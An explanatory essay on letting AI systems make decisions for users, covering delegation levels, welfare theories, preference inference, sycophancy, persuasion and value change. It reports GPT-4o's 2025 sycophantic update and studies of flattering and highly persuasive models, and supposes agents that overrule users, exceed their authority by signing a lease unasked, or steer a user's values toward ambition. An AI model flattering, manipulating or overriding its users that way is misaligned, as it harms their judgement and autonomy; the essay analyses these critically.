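# Delegating decisions to AI systems that choose better than their users: autonomy, welfare and oversight

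## What does it mean to let an AI decide for you?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it make or carry out a choice that a person could have made. The user is the person whose decision it is and for whom the system acts. People have long handed choices to doctors, brokers, travel agents and spouses. Chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, at any hour, at little or no cost. Some AI systems, called agents, also act for their users, for example by buying, booking or writing to other people. If such a system could predict what will be good for a user more accurately than the user can, the user would have a reason to let it decide. The strength of that reason depends on what "good for the user" means and how much of the decision the user delegates.

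### How common it is

Very many people could now take a decision to an AI system, though nobody has a clean count of how many decisions they do take to one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed OpenAI's chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" (drafting, planning, programming) and 11% as "Expressing". OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion by September 2026. The number of distinct people may be lower. The 2025 study counted login credentials and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could count twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over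 number of ChatGPT users* points out.

Much of this use has nothing to do with making decisions. "Asking" includes factual questions, and even the practical guidance category, which United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts at around 29% of use, includes tutoring and workout plans. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers a narrower measure. Of its 121 participants, 45% said they ask a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never do. This was a small group of heavy users (43% used chatbots several times a day), so the results are a poor guide to the general public. They do suggest that among people who already use these systems a lot, it is ordinary to ask them about personal decisions.

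### Five degrees of delegation

Asking an AI for advice and giving it control of a bank account are both delegation in a loose sense, so it helps to name the steps between them.

- Information: the user asks what two health insurance plans cover, then picks one.
- Recommendation: the user asks which of the two plans to take, gets an answer, and follows it or doesn't.
- Action after approval: an agent finds a pair of running shoes, fills in the order and waits for the user to press the button.
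- Action within set limits: an agent reorders the groceries every week without asking, so long as the bill stays under $100 and nothing contains nuts.
- Standing authority over an area of life: an agent runs the household's bills and contracts. It decides which suppliers to keep and when to switch, and the user reads a monthly summary, or doesn't.

A user who asks an AI only for information still weighs the options. If the user asks for a recommendation, the AI weighs them and the user keeps a veto. A user who sets limits chooses a rule and lets the AI decide individual cases within it. A user who grants standing authority also relies on the AI to notice when there is a decision to make.

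Engineers have used ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer with only an off-switch. They argue that developers choose an agent's level, whatever its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Evidence that an AI chooses well therefore does not by itself settle how much it may do without asking.

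A small change of wording can turn a request for options into a request for a decision, as when someone asks a chatbot for a plan for the evening instead of some ways to spend it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to real messages to chatbots. Among messages about choosing what to do, 44% in a collection from 2023 and 2024 asked the model to decide, as did 45% in a collection from 2026. In about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 volunteers, requests for a decision made up a growing share of personal questions over the years, while the share of requests for options shrank. The volunteers also underestimated how often they asked the AI to judge or decide for them. The study recruited people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone, and the messages do not show whether people took the advice.

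Products on sale in late 2026 allow higher levels of delegation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that lets an agent complete a purchase but requires a security check from the user every time, which is action after approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company means to give agents more control eventually. Action within set limits already exists for other tasks. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let users choose whether a connected app asks permission always, before any change, or only before important changes. A user who picks the last option also gives up the small decision, in each case, of whether a change is important. The products closest to standing authority are "dots", always-on agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users give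 these agents goals and define what they may do on their own. Few people want to delegate all or none of every task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of survey responses would hand over an entire task and 16% none of it.

### Expected value: stay or move?

The case for letting a better predictor decide is easiest to see with numbers. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Take a user who has a job and an offer of another one in a different city. Staying is worth 50. Moving is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. The user thinks the move has a 40% chance of going well, so the expected value of moving is

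0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

That is less than 50, and the user should stay. Now suppose an AI system knows more, perhaps about the new employer's finances or about how people with similar careers fared after similar moves. It puts the chance at 60%:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

The user should move, given this forecast. The user and the AI disagree about only one probability, and the better choice changes when that probability passes 50%.

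On this scale, 0 is the worse result of moving, not a worthless life, and 100 is the better result. A user who rates staying at 50 considers it exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. Someone who hates gambling with their livelihood would rate staying higher. An expected value of 60 means that, if the AI is right, four in ten moves like this one will still go badly, so a bad result doesn't by itself show that the advice was bad.

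So far the AI's advantage lies entirely in the forecast. The 50, the 100 and the 0 are another matter. They record how much each outcome matters to this particular user, and the AI may have them wrong. Here is the same choice with different values put in:

| The user's situation | Staying | Good move | Bad move | Moving, at 40% | Moving, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 50 | 100 | 0 | 40: stay | 60: move |
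| An ageing parent lives nearby | 65 | 100 | 0 | 40: stay | 60: stay |
| The new work is less interesting than it looks | 50 | 80 | 0 | 32: stay | 48: stay |
| A failed move would also mean debt | 50 | 100 | −30 | 22: stay | 48: stay |
| The present job is miserable | 35 | 100 | 0 | 40: move | 60: move |

An AI that doesn't know about the first user's ageing parent will assume that staying is worth 50 and recommend the move. Although its forecast is right, moving is 5 points worse than staying for this user. The user, whose own forecast is off by 20 percentage points, stays and does better. For the user with the miserable job, the AI's better forecast makes no difference, because both forecasts favour leaving. Moving beats staying when the chance of success is greater than (S − B) / (G − B), where S is the value of staying, G of a good move and B of a bad one. A better forecast therefore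 helps only if it falls on the other side of this threshold from the user's own, and the threshold depends only on how much the user values each outcome.

### What the numbers measure

The usual measure of a better choice is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, and since Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s they have mostly sorted their theories into three groups.

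Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasant experience, and that suffering counts against it. On this view, the numbers in the job example represent how life after the move would feel, from the commute to the lonely first winter. A system with good records of how other people felt after such moves might forecast this rather well. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that feeds a person perfectly convincing pleasant experiences for life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and if their refusal is sensible, something besides experience matters to them.

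Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants. A user who wants the children to grow up near their grandparents loses something by moving away, even if the whole family is happy in the new city. The user may not be the authority on welfare under this view, even though the desires are the user's own, because people can want things based on bad information, and what they choose, what they say they want and what they would want after careful thought can all differ.

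Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health. On this view, a user who moves to a pleasant, well-paid but friendless life may be doing badly without noticing. One worry is who decides what goes on the list, especially when one company's system advises a great many people. Some philosophers include autonomy itself. A successful move may then be worth more if the user chose it than if an AI did, in which case the two calculations should not both value it at 100.

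These theories usually agree. A job that brings pain, frustrates the user's plans and destroys friendships is bad according to all of them. But they can judge the same predicted outcome differently, so the claim that an AI can predict what is good for someone is incomplete until its developer says which kind of good it predicts.

There may also be no single set of numbers. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that many life choices involve values with no common scale. His example is a choice between working as an accountant and working as a musician, where only financial security and artistic pleasure matter. Accounting gives more security and music more pleasure, and neither job may be better overall. If the two were equal, raising the accountant's salary by $500 a year should make accounting the better choice,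 but often it would not. Kozlovski concludes that the jobs are "on a par", neither better, worse nor equal, and that there is no right answer for a calculation to find.

The $500 test is suggestive but not conclusive. Someone who simply doesn't know which job is better would also shrug at $500, so the test can't show whether the question has no answer or the person just doesn't know it. Kozlovski also grants that some cases are clear, such as a highly paid position in music. Still, the argument shows that the job example works only if the user can say, at least roughly, how staying compares with a gamble on moving. If the user can't, an AI may still forecast what each life would be like, but the forecast won't settle the decision.

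### Autonomy, help and being overruled

For choices of this sort Kozlovski thinks people have to commit themselves to being one kind of person or another, and that in doing so they act as authors of their lives. That is a demanding version of a more general idea. Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values. (Engineers also speak of an agent's autonomy, by which they mean how far it can run without its user; the two senses have little in common beyond the word.)

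A person can delegate some decisions and remain autonomous. Conn (2017) notes in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* that most people let a map application choose the route but would not want the car to choose the destination. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, gives the example of a walking robot whose operator does not mind that it chooses where to place each foot, having decided to leave that to the robot. Greene suggests that people care about having decided which decisions the machine makes. On this account, a user who hands over the grocery orders for good reasons, and can take them back, is exercising autonomy. Even asking an AI for a verdict can help users judge for themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people's reactions to a coin toss revealed what they already wanted, and disappointment at an AI's recommendation can reveal the same thing.

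Being overruled by an AI is different from being helped by it, even when the outcome is the same. In the job offer example, suppose the AI's 60% estimate is correct. The AI helps if it reports the estimate and its grounds, and the user is persuaded and moves. It also helps if the user has told it beforehand, "Accept for me if you put the chance above 55%", and it accepts, because the user set the rule and could have withdrawn it. But the AI overrules the user if it accepts the offer after they decide to stay, quietly fails to send their refusal, or leaves the best reasons for staying out of its summary to get a yes. The user ends up in the same job with the same chance of success in every case, but has agreed to it only in the cases of help. Interfering with a person's choice without their consent, for their own good, is paternalism, even when the forecast behind it is good.

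Consent comes in degrees too, which is why standing authority is the hardest arrangement to classify. A user who tells an agent to "look after my career" has agreed to something, but surely not to the agent accepting a new job for them. Greene puts the general problem as a question, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who asks an employee to solve a problem expects the employee to know, without being told, not to break the law or spend all the company's money on it. AI agents that act on their own initiative constantly depend on this kind of unspoken understanding. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises agents that "find ways to help before you ask", and one of its examples is watching for apartments that suit the user's budget. A user who didn't ask for listings can ignore them, but an agent that signed a lease unasked would exceed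 what the user had agreed to, even if the apartment were perfect.

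## Should an AI follow what people choose or what they would want on reflection?

An AI agent searching for an apartment for a user can judge what the user wants in three ways. It can infer a revealed preference from the user's choices, such as mostly opening listings for lofts in the city centre. It can ask for a stated preference, and the user may answer that a garden and a short commute matter most. Or it can try to predict a reflective preference, which is what the user would want after informed and careful thought. After visiting a few places, adding up the rent and sleeping on it, the user might settle on a plain flat ten minutes from a sister's house. When these preferences point to different apartments, someone has to decide which preference the agent follows, and in practice that is usually the agent's developer.

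### What choices reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without guessing what people were thinking. On this theory, a shopper who takes apples when pears were also within budget prefers apples. If the shopper never reverses such choices, an economist can assemble them into a ranking. The approach suits AI developers because users produce choices all day at no extra cost, and because those choices may show what surveys miss, such as when a person who says they love documentaries watches something else every night. Developers rank feeds by clicks and viewing time, and they train chatbots partly on which of two answers people pick.

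Inferring what people want from what they choose works only if they choose what they want. Someone who misses the deadline for a pension scheme may still want a pension. An observer therefore also needs a theory of when and how people fail to do what is best by their own standards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that tries to recover goals from behaviour, researchers often assume that people usually pick the better option and otherwise make random mistakes. Random mistakes average out over many observations, but human mistakes often don't, because people put off unpleasant tasks, fear losses and forget things in regular ways. If a dieter overeats every evening, a system that allows only for random mistakes will infer that the dieter wants to overeat.

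Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much inferring a person's preferences depends on the theory of mistakes. They divided a person into two parts. The reward function records how good each action is for that person in each situation. The planner covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including haste, bias and bad memory. An observer sees only the behaviour. They proved that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof is that there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly the behaviour in question. Here are four accounts of a user who turns down a job in another city.

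| What the user values | How the user turns values into choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Living near an ageing parent | Reasons well | Declines |
| The more exciting career | Exaggerates the risk of failure | Declines |
| Nothing at all | Does whatever this user does | Declines |
| Living far from the parent | Gets every choice exactly backwards | Declines |

If a user reasons well and wants to be near a parent, an AI should help them stay. If nerves got in the way of a user's career, it should encourage them to reconsider. And if a user always chose the opposite of what they would want on reflection, the AI should do the opposite of what they ask.

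More data won't settle which of the four accounts is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the accounts still fit equally well. This counts against the hope that an AI will learn what is good for people simply by getting better at predicting them. A cautious AI can't limit the damage either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

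A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last two rows, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the silly explanations were among the shortest, since "does whatever this user does" adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is long because it has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number will sway a person's bid for chocolate, and why it sways bids for wine less. The account in which the user gets everything backwards is about as simple as the realistic one, because it differs by two minus signs.

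These results have weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, as the two researchers acknowledge, and their argument that realistic accounts are long is qualitative, not a proof. People also regularly work out one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which nobody could have learned from observing behaviour alone. Treating regret as a sign of error would be one example. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many such assumptions, which may be why chatbots don't treat their users as always choosing the opposite of what they want. But these assumptions come from other people, so the model may mistake a user's unusual goals for errors.

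Users face a similar problem when they judge an AI by its recommendations. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser that ranks the options but may misread which ones are on offer, as when someone asks for an economics paper and gets one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas prove that every recommendation can match the user's preferences even when the AI's own ranking differs from the user's. In their three-option example, one can infer from the recommendations that the AI ranks one option above another, but not where it ranks the third. A long run of good advice is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the AI will advise well on an unfamiliar choice.

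### How longer use can mean lower welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what happens when a well-meaning company has the wrong theory of its users' mistakes. They start with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

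In their model, a user looks at a stream of posts or videos and has two decision-making systems. System 2 thinks ahead. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item grips it, the user moves on to the next item before system 2 has considered leaving. Take some numbers. Each item is worth 2 to system 2 for as long as the user is interested, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, so the net gain is 1 per item. After each item there is a 90% chance that the interest lasts. The user then gets ten worthwhile items on average and gains 10. Once the interest has gone, every further item gives nothing and costs 1, but the user stays for as long as items keep gripping system 1. Kleinberg and his colleagues call this quality "moreishness". If v is the value of an item, q the chance that interest lasts and p the chance that an item grips system 1, then

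items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more so | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 2 | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

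Two of these users view 19 items. One gains 19 from the visit and the other gains 1, but a company that records only viewing cannot tell them apart. If its engineers make the content more moreish step by step, viewing will rise at every step until p passes about 0.91, when the user sees that visits are no longer worthwhile and quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, viewing peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. The company in the model wants to make users happy but measures their happiness by viewing time.

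Removing gripping content would also be a mistake. Suppose that more gripping items are also somewhat better, so that each is worth 2 + p. Welfare then rises from 10 to almost 15 as p goes from 0 to about 0.68, before falling to zero near p = 0.95. An engineer would need to know which side of the peak users are on, but can't tell from viewing time, because it rises on both sides.

The model is simple, and Kleinberg and his colleagues did not fit these numbers to real users. It also makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that system 2's preferences count as the person's real preferences and system 1 only interferes with them. Few people would object to this assumption when the choice is about potato chips, but it is less obviously right for someone whose system 2 preferences are those of a workaholic.

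### Asking people

A host who is unsure whether to serve more chips can ask the guest. Asking can reveal things that behaviour doesn't, such as whether the guest regrets the last bowl, but the answer depends on how the question is asked. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence of this from several decades of psychology. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. They also rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose among them, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that people often construct a preference while answering, which would mean that an AI that asks people what they prefer also helps shape their preferences.

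Reflection can still make people's answers more useful. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that talks users through their judgements. In one experiment, 21 participants watched a simulated character gather apples around other characters' orchards and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system guessed which features each participant was basing their judgements on, suggested others they might have overlooked and asked for a response. A language model then predicted how the participant would judge new cases. Across this experiment and another with nine people on dilemmas for self-driving cars, the predictions were 9–12% more accurate than without the reflective dialogue. Participants differed widely over what respect required, so one average standard would have served many of them badly.

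These studies are small, and participants judged the test cases after talking to the system. The dialogue may have raised the score by helping them discover what they already thought about respect, or by giving them a view that the model then predicted.

### What a wiser self would want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the ability to disown one's own desires was central to being a person. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and wants not to act on it, and another who is happy with it. Both make the same choice to take the drug. An AI that blocked the dealer's number would carry out the unwilling addict's wish but thwart the willing addict's.

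But sometimes the second-order desire is the one that needs correcting. A gay teenager in a hostile town may desperately want not to be attracted to other boys. The wish comes from his neighbours and from fear, and an AI that always sided with second-order desires would help to enforce it. For a desire of any order, it matters how the person came by it and what they know.

Ideal-adviser theories are meant to incorporate this. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, circumstances and history and makes no errors of reasoning. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's place.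 The wording is roundabout because Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he has no wish to read a guidebook, but he would want Lonnie to read one.

This view appeals to people designing AI advisers. A system with access to a user's medical records and bank statements, and to most of what people have written about medicine and personal finance, is well placed to recommend water instead of milk. That recommendation also serves the aim Lonnie already had, since he wanted to feel better and water will achieve that.

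The theory faces a harder problem when the choice is between whole lives. Someone comparing life as a monk with life as a trader needs to know what each is like to live. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no single adviser could hold all this knowledge at once. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be not knowing what the outside world offers, and an adviser who knows this cannot have that experience. If the adviser lived each life in turn and forgot it before the next, nobody would remember them all and be able to compare them. If the adviser recovered all the memories at the end, defenders of the theory would have to explain why the adviser's reaction to so many memories at once deserves trust.

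Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds a worry about identity. Appreciating some lives takes a certain temperament, and someone who has taken on the temperament for every possible life may no longer be recognisably the person who needed advice. A shy, devout farmer may have little reason to defer to an adviser changed that much. Lonnie has a reason to defer to Lonnie-Plus, who differs from him only in knowing a few facts about dehydration. An ideal adviser's authority seems to weaken as the idealisation grows, and no theorist has said exactly where it ends.

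Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a related standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), under which an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, and much of the proposal concerns how far different people's wishes would agree. Applied to one person, the standard means predicting where that person's own thinking would lead. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say the man wants box B, even though he chose box A.

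Yudkowsky also named ways an extrapolation can go wrong, and they apply to one person too. "Spread" means the person could reach many different conclusions depending on which book they read first. "Muddle" means their wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The box case has hardly any distance, because the man needs to hear only one sentence and would thank the AI for it. If an AI announces that after ten thousand years of reflection the user would want to leave their spouse, the distance is enormous, and the user cannot tell a correct extrapolation from a malfunction. When the distance is short in a personal decision, the AI can tell the user what it knows and let them reflect for themselves.

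### Is there an error-free chooser inside?

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a less speculative test, based on people's actual choices and the "ancillary conditions" under which they make them, such as the time of day, the wording of the offer or the order of the menu. One option is better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, under any of the conditions considered relevant. An office worker might order fruit when choosing a day ahead and cake when hungry. On this test, neither is better for the worker, although both may be better than the stale sandwich they never order. An AI that followed this test would rarely go against a user, and would often have no advice to give.

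To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made in error. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The visitor does not want to be hit and would agree that the choice rested on a factual mistake. But an analyst can discard a hungry person's order for cake only by deciding that hunger distorts judgement, and a cook might think that hunger is the best condition in which to judge food.

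*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every attempt to correct people's preferences relies on a view about how people ought to live and choose. When somebody puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to decide what counts as full information or as an ancillary condition, and the preferences themselves cannot settle that.

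Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a more fundamental objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct for mistakes tacitly picture a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that removing the shell's errors would reveal the chooser's true preferences. No psychological evidence shows that such a chooser exists. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with unlimited intelligence and attention, the customer may still find the cake more tempting at the front than at the back, which is not an error of logic. An analyst can therefore correct every mistake and still find that what the customer wants depends on the display.

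This undermines the hope that a clever enough AI could always discover what the user really wants, because in some cases there may be nothing to discover. People can still make mistakes, though. The visitor who steps in front of a bus has made one, and so has Lonnie, and both would agree as soon as they heard the facts. An AI has good reason to correct errors that the user would recognise at once, but much less reason to pick one of the user's moods and treat it as their true self.

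Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems altogether. A ranking of options leaves out people's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. It also requires people to be able to compare every pair of options, which Kozlovski's accountant and musician could not do. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Human professions already work this way. A good doctor follows norms about evidence, candour and consent, rather than handing out whatever patients ask for or calculating what each would want after infinite reflection.

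The norms of a role are a good guide to how an AI should behave but a poorer guide to what it should recommend. A career adviser's norms rule out lying about salaries and taking bribes from employers, but the adviser still has to give advice about the job in the other city, and for that it needs to know what the user cares about.

### Flattery

Chatbots are a well-documented case of users rewarding behaviour that does not serve them. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models thousands of requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on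 whether the writer of a post behaved badly. Members had voted against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case in which someone left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

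Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on 2,405 people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a model that either took their side or did not. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

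The study compared the flattering model only with one that disapproved of the user's conduct, so some of the gap may come from harsh answers that made people more contrite. For the real conflicts, there was no vote on who was at fault, and some of these participants may have been right not to apologise. The other two experiments used scenarios in which the crowd had blamed the person in question, and the effects there were larger. The models date from the era of GPT-4o, and later ones may flatter more or less. The result relevant to delegation is that users preferred the adviser that moved their judgement away from other people's.

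Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering and agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behavior to changes in reinforcement learning, in which a company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

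OpenAI's small trials suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off". The company had no specific test for sycophancy, went with the users and later said this was the wrong call. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is a revealed preference about one answer, given seconds after reading it. In Kleinberg's terms, many of the ratings may have come from system 1. A later section covers the incentives that might lead companies to keep such a version on sale.

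### How far AI can change people's minds

AI systems can give people new views as well as flatter the ones they already hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarises an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in the UK, which found that developers could train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest ones.

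Asking an AI whether to take a job starts the kind of direct conversation that these studies tested, but they dealt with political opinions and donations, and few experiments have examined life plans. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as medical school and engineering. Most talked for at least seven minutes with an animated, artificially aged version of themselves, which spoke in a copy of their voice and claimed to have taken one of the paths thirty years ago. Those who met a future self for each option changed their choice in 34.2% of cases, compared with 10.8% in a control group that thought the decision over alone. Meeting a future self for only one option appeared to make people more likely to choose it, but the evidence was weak by the usual statistical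 standards.

One group also met a future self from a path they had never mentioned, which the AI had made up from their stated goals. Someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. By the end, 8 of the 40 people in this group (20.0%) favoured a new option of this sort, against 1 of 37 (2.7%) in the control group. The study recorded what they said that day and did not follow up on what they did. All the future selves were contented, because the designers had the system describe how each path could turn out well. The percentages therefore can't show whether the eight people were helped to see an option they had overlooked or were persuaded by a favourable portrayal.

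### Does later approval justify the change?

Suppose a user gives an agent standing authority over their career. The user likes a quiet life near family. Over a year, the agent sends them stories about founders, praises every sign of ambition and arranges meetings with people who work eighty hours a week. The user takes a demanding job in a distant city and two years later sincerely says it was the right choice. The agent seems to have done well by the standard of reflective preference, because the user has experienced the new life, thought about it and approves of it.

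L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some ordinary choices change the preferences people would use to judge them. Before having a first child, people can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and having the child changes what they care about. A childless person may decide against it based on their present preferences, but the parent they would have become might be horrified at the thought, and neither can judge the choice neutrally. Paul suggests that such a choice comes down to whether a person wants to find out who they would become.

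Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks that expected value can still cope if a person gives weight both to present values and to the values they will have later. Suppose that the user now rates the quiet life at 60 and the demanding job at 40. If they take the job they will come to rate it at 80, and if they stay they will go on rating the quiet life at 60. With a weight of w on the present self and 1 − w on the later one, the job is worth

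40w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 40w,

which is more than 60 when w is below one half. A person who gives their later self more weight than their present self should take the job. Pettigrew does not think that there is one correct set of weights for everybody.

A persuasive AI could easily abuse this calculation. If the agent persuades the user more strongly, so that they end up rating the job at 100, the job is worth 100 − 60w and wins whenever w is below two thirds. The agent has improved the user's opinion of the job without improving the job itself, and any rule that gives weight to later approval rewards it for doing so.

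*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In its framework, the AI's actions can change a person's values, and every standard method of training an AI favours the values of some particular moment. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of the results, methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's early values, training on human ratings favours later ones, and feeds optimised for engagement favour the values of the moment. Carroll and colleagues also examine a very safe rule, under which the AI acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person might come to have. Almost no action passes this test. Even recommending a novel would usually fail, because the person might come to have values by which no recommendation would have been better.

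Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to limit the change. They require that users endorse the outcome when they look back, but they add other conditions. One is a cap on influence. A developer would compare how a user's preferences are likely to develop with the AI and under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor, and would limit both the total difference and the size of any single step. Another condition is that the AI must not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate. The agent with the stories about founders would probably exceed the cap, and also fail the accuracy condition if it left out the founders who went bankrupt.

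Nobody can yet apply these conditions with numbers. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a change in preferences and how large the cap should be, and they admit that choosing a baseline is a value judgement. A cap on the amount of change also treats a good teacher and a cult recruiter alike if they change a person equally. Kanwal and Tran point out that people sometimes need a large change, as when addiction or discrimination has formed their preferences.

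Approval is good evidence when it could easily have gone the other way. A user who moves to a city without any coaching and loves it has learned something, because they might have hated it. But if an agent coached the user and could have made them just as enthusiastic about staying at home, their enthusiasm for the city is mainly evidence of the agent's skill. This doesn't rule out every deliberate change an AI makes. A user may ask an AI to help them learn to enjoy running or opera, and be delighted when it works. Their approval was predictable too, but they already had a second-order desire, in Frankfurt's sense, for the new taste, and could have stopped the project at any point. The user with the quiet life never asked to become ambitious. The agent could have asked them in the first week whether they wanted to, while they still had their old values.

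## Do AI systems know what is good for people better than people do?

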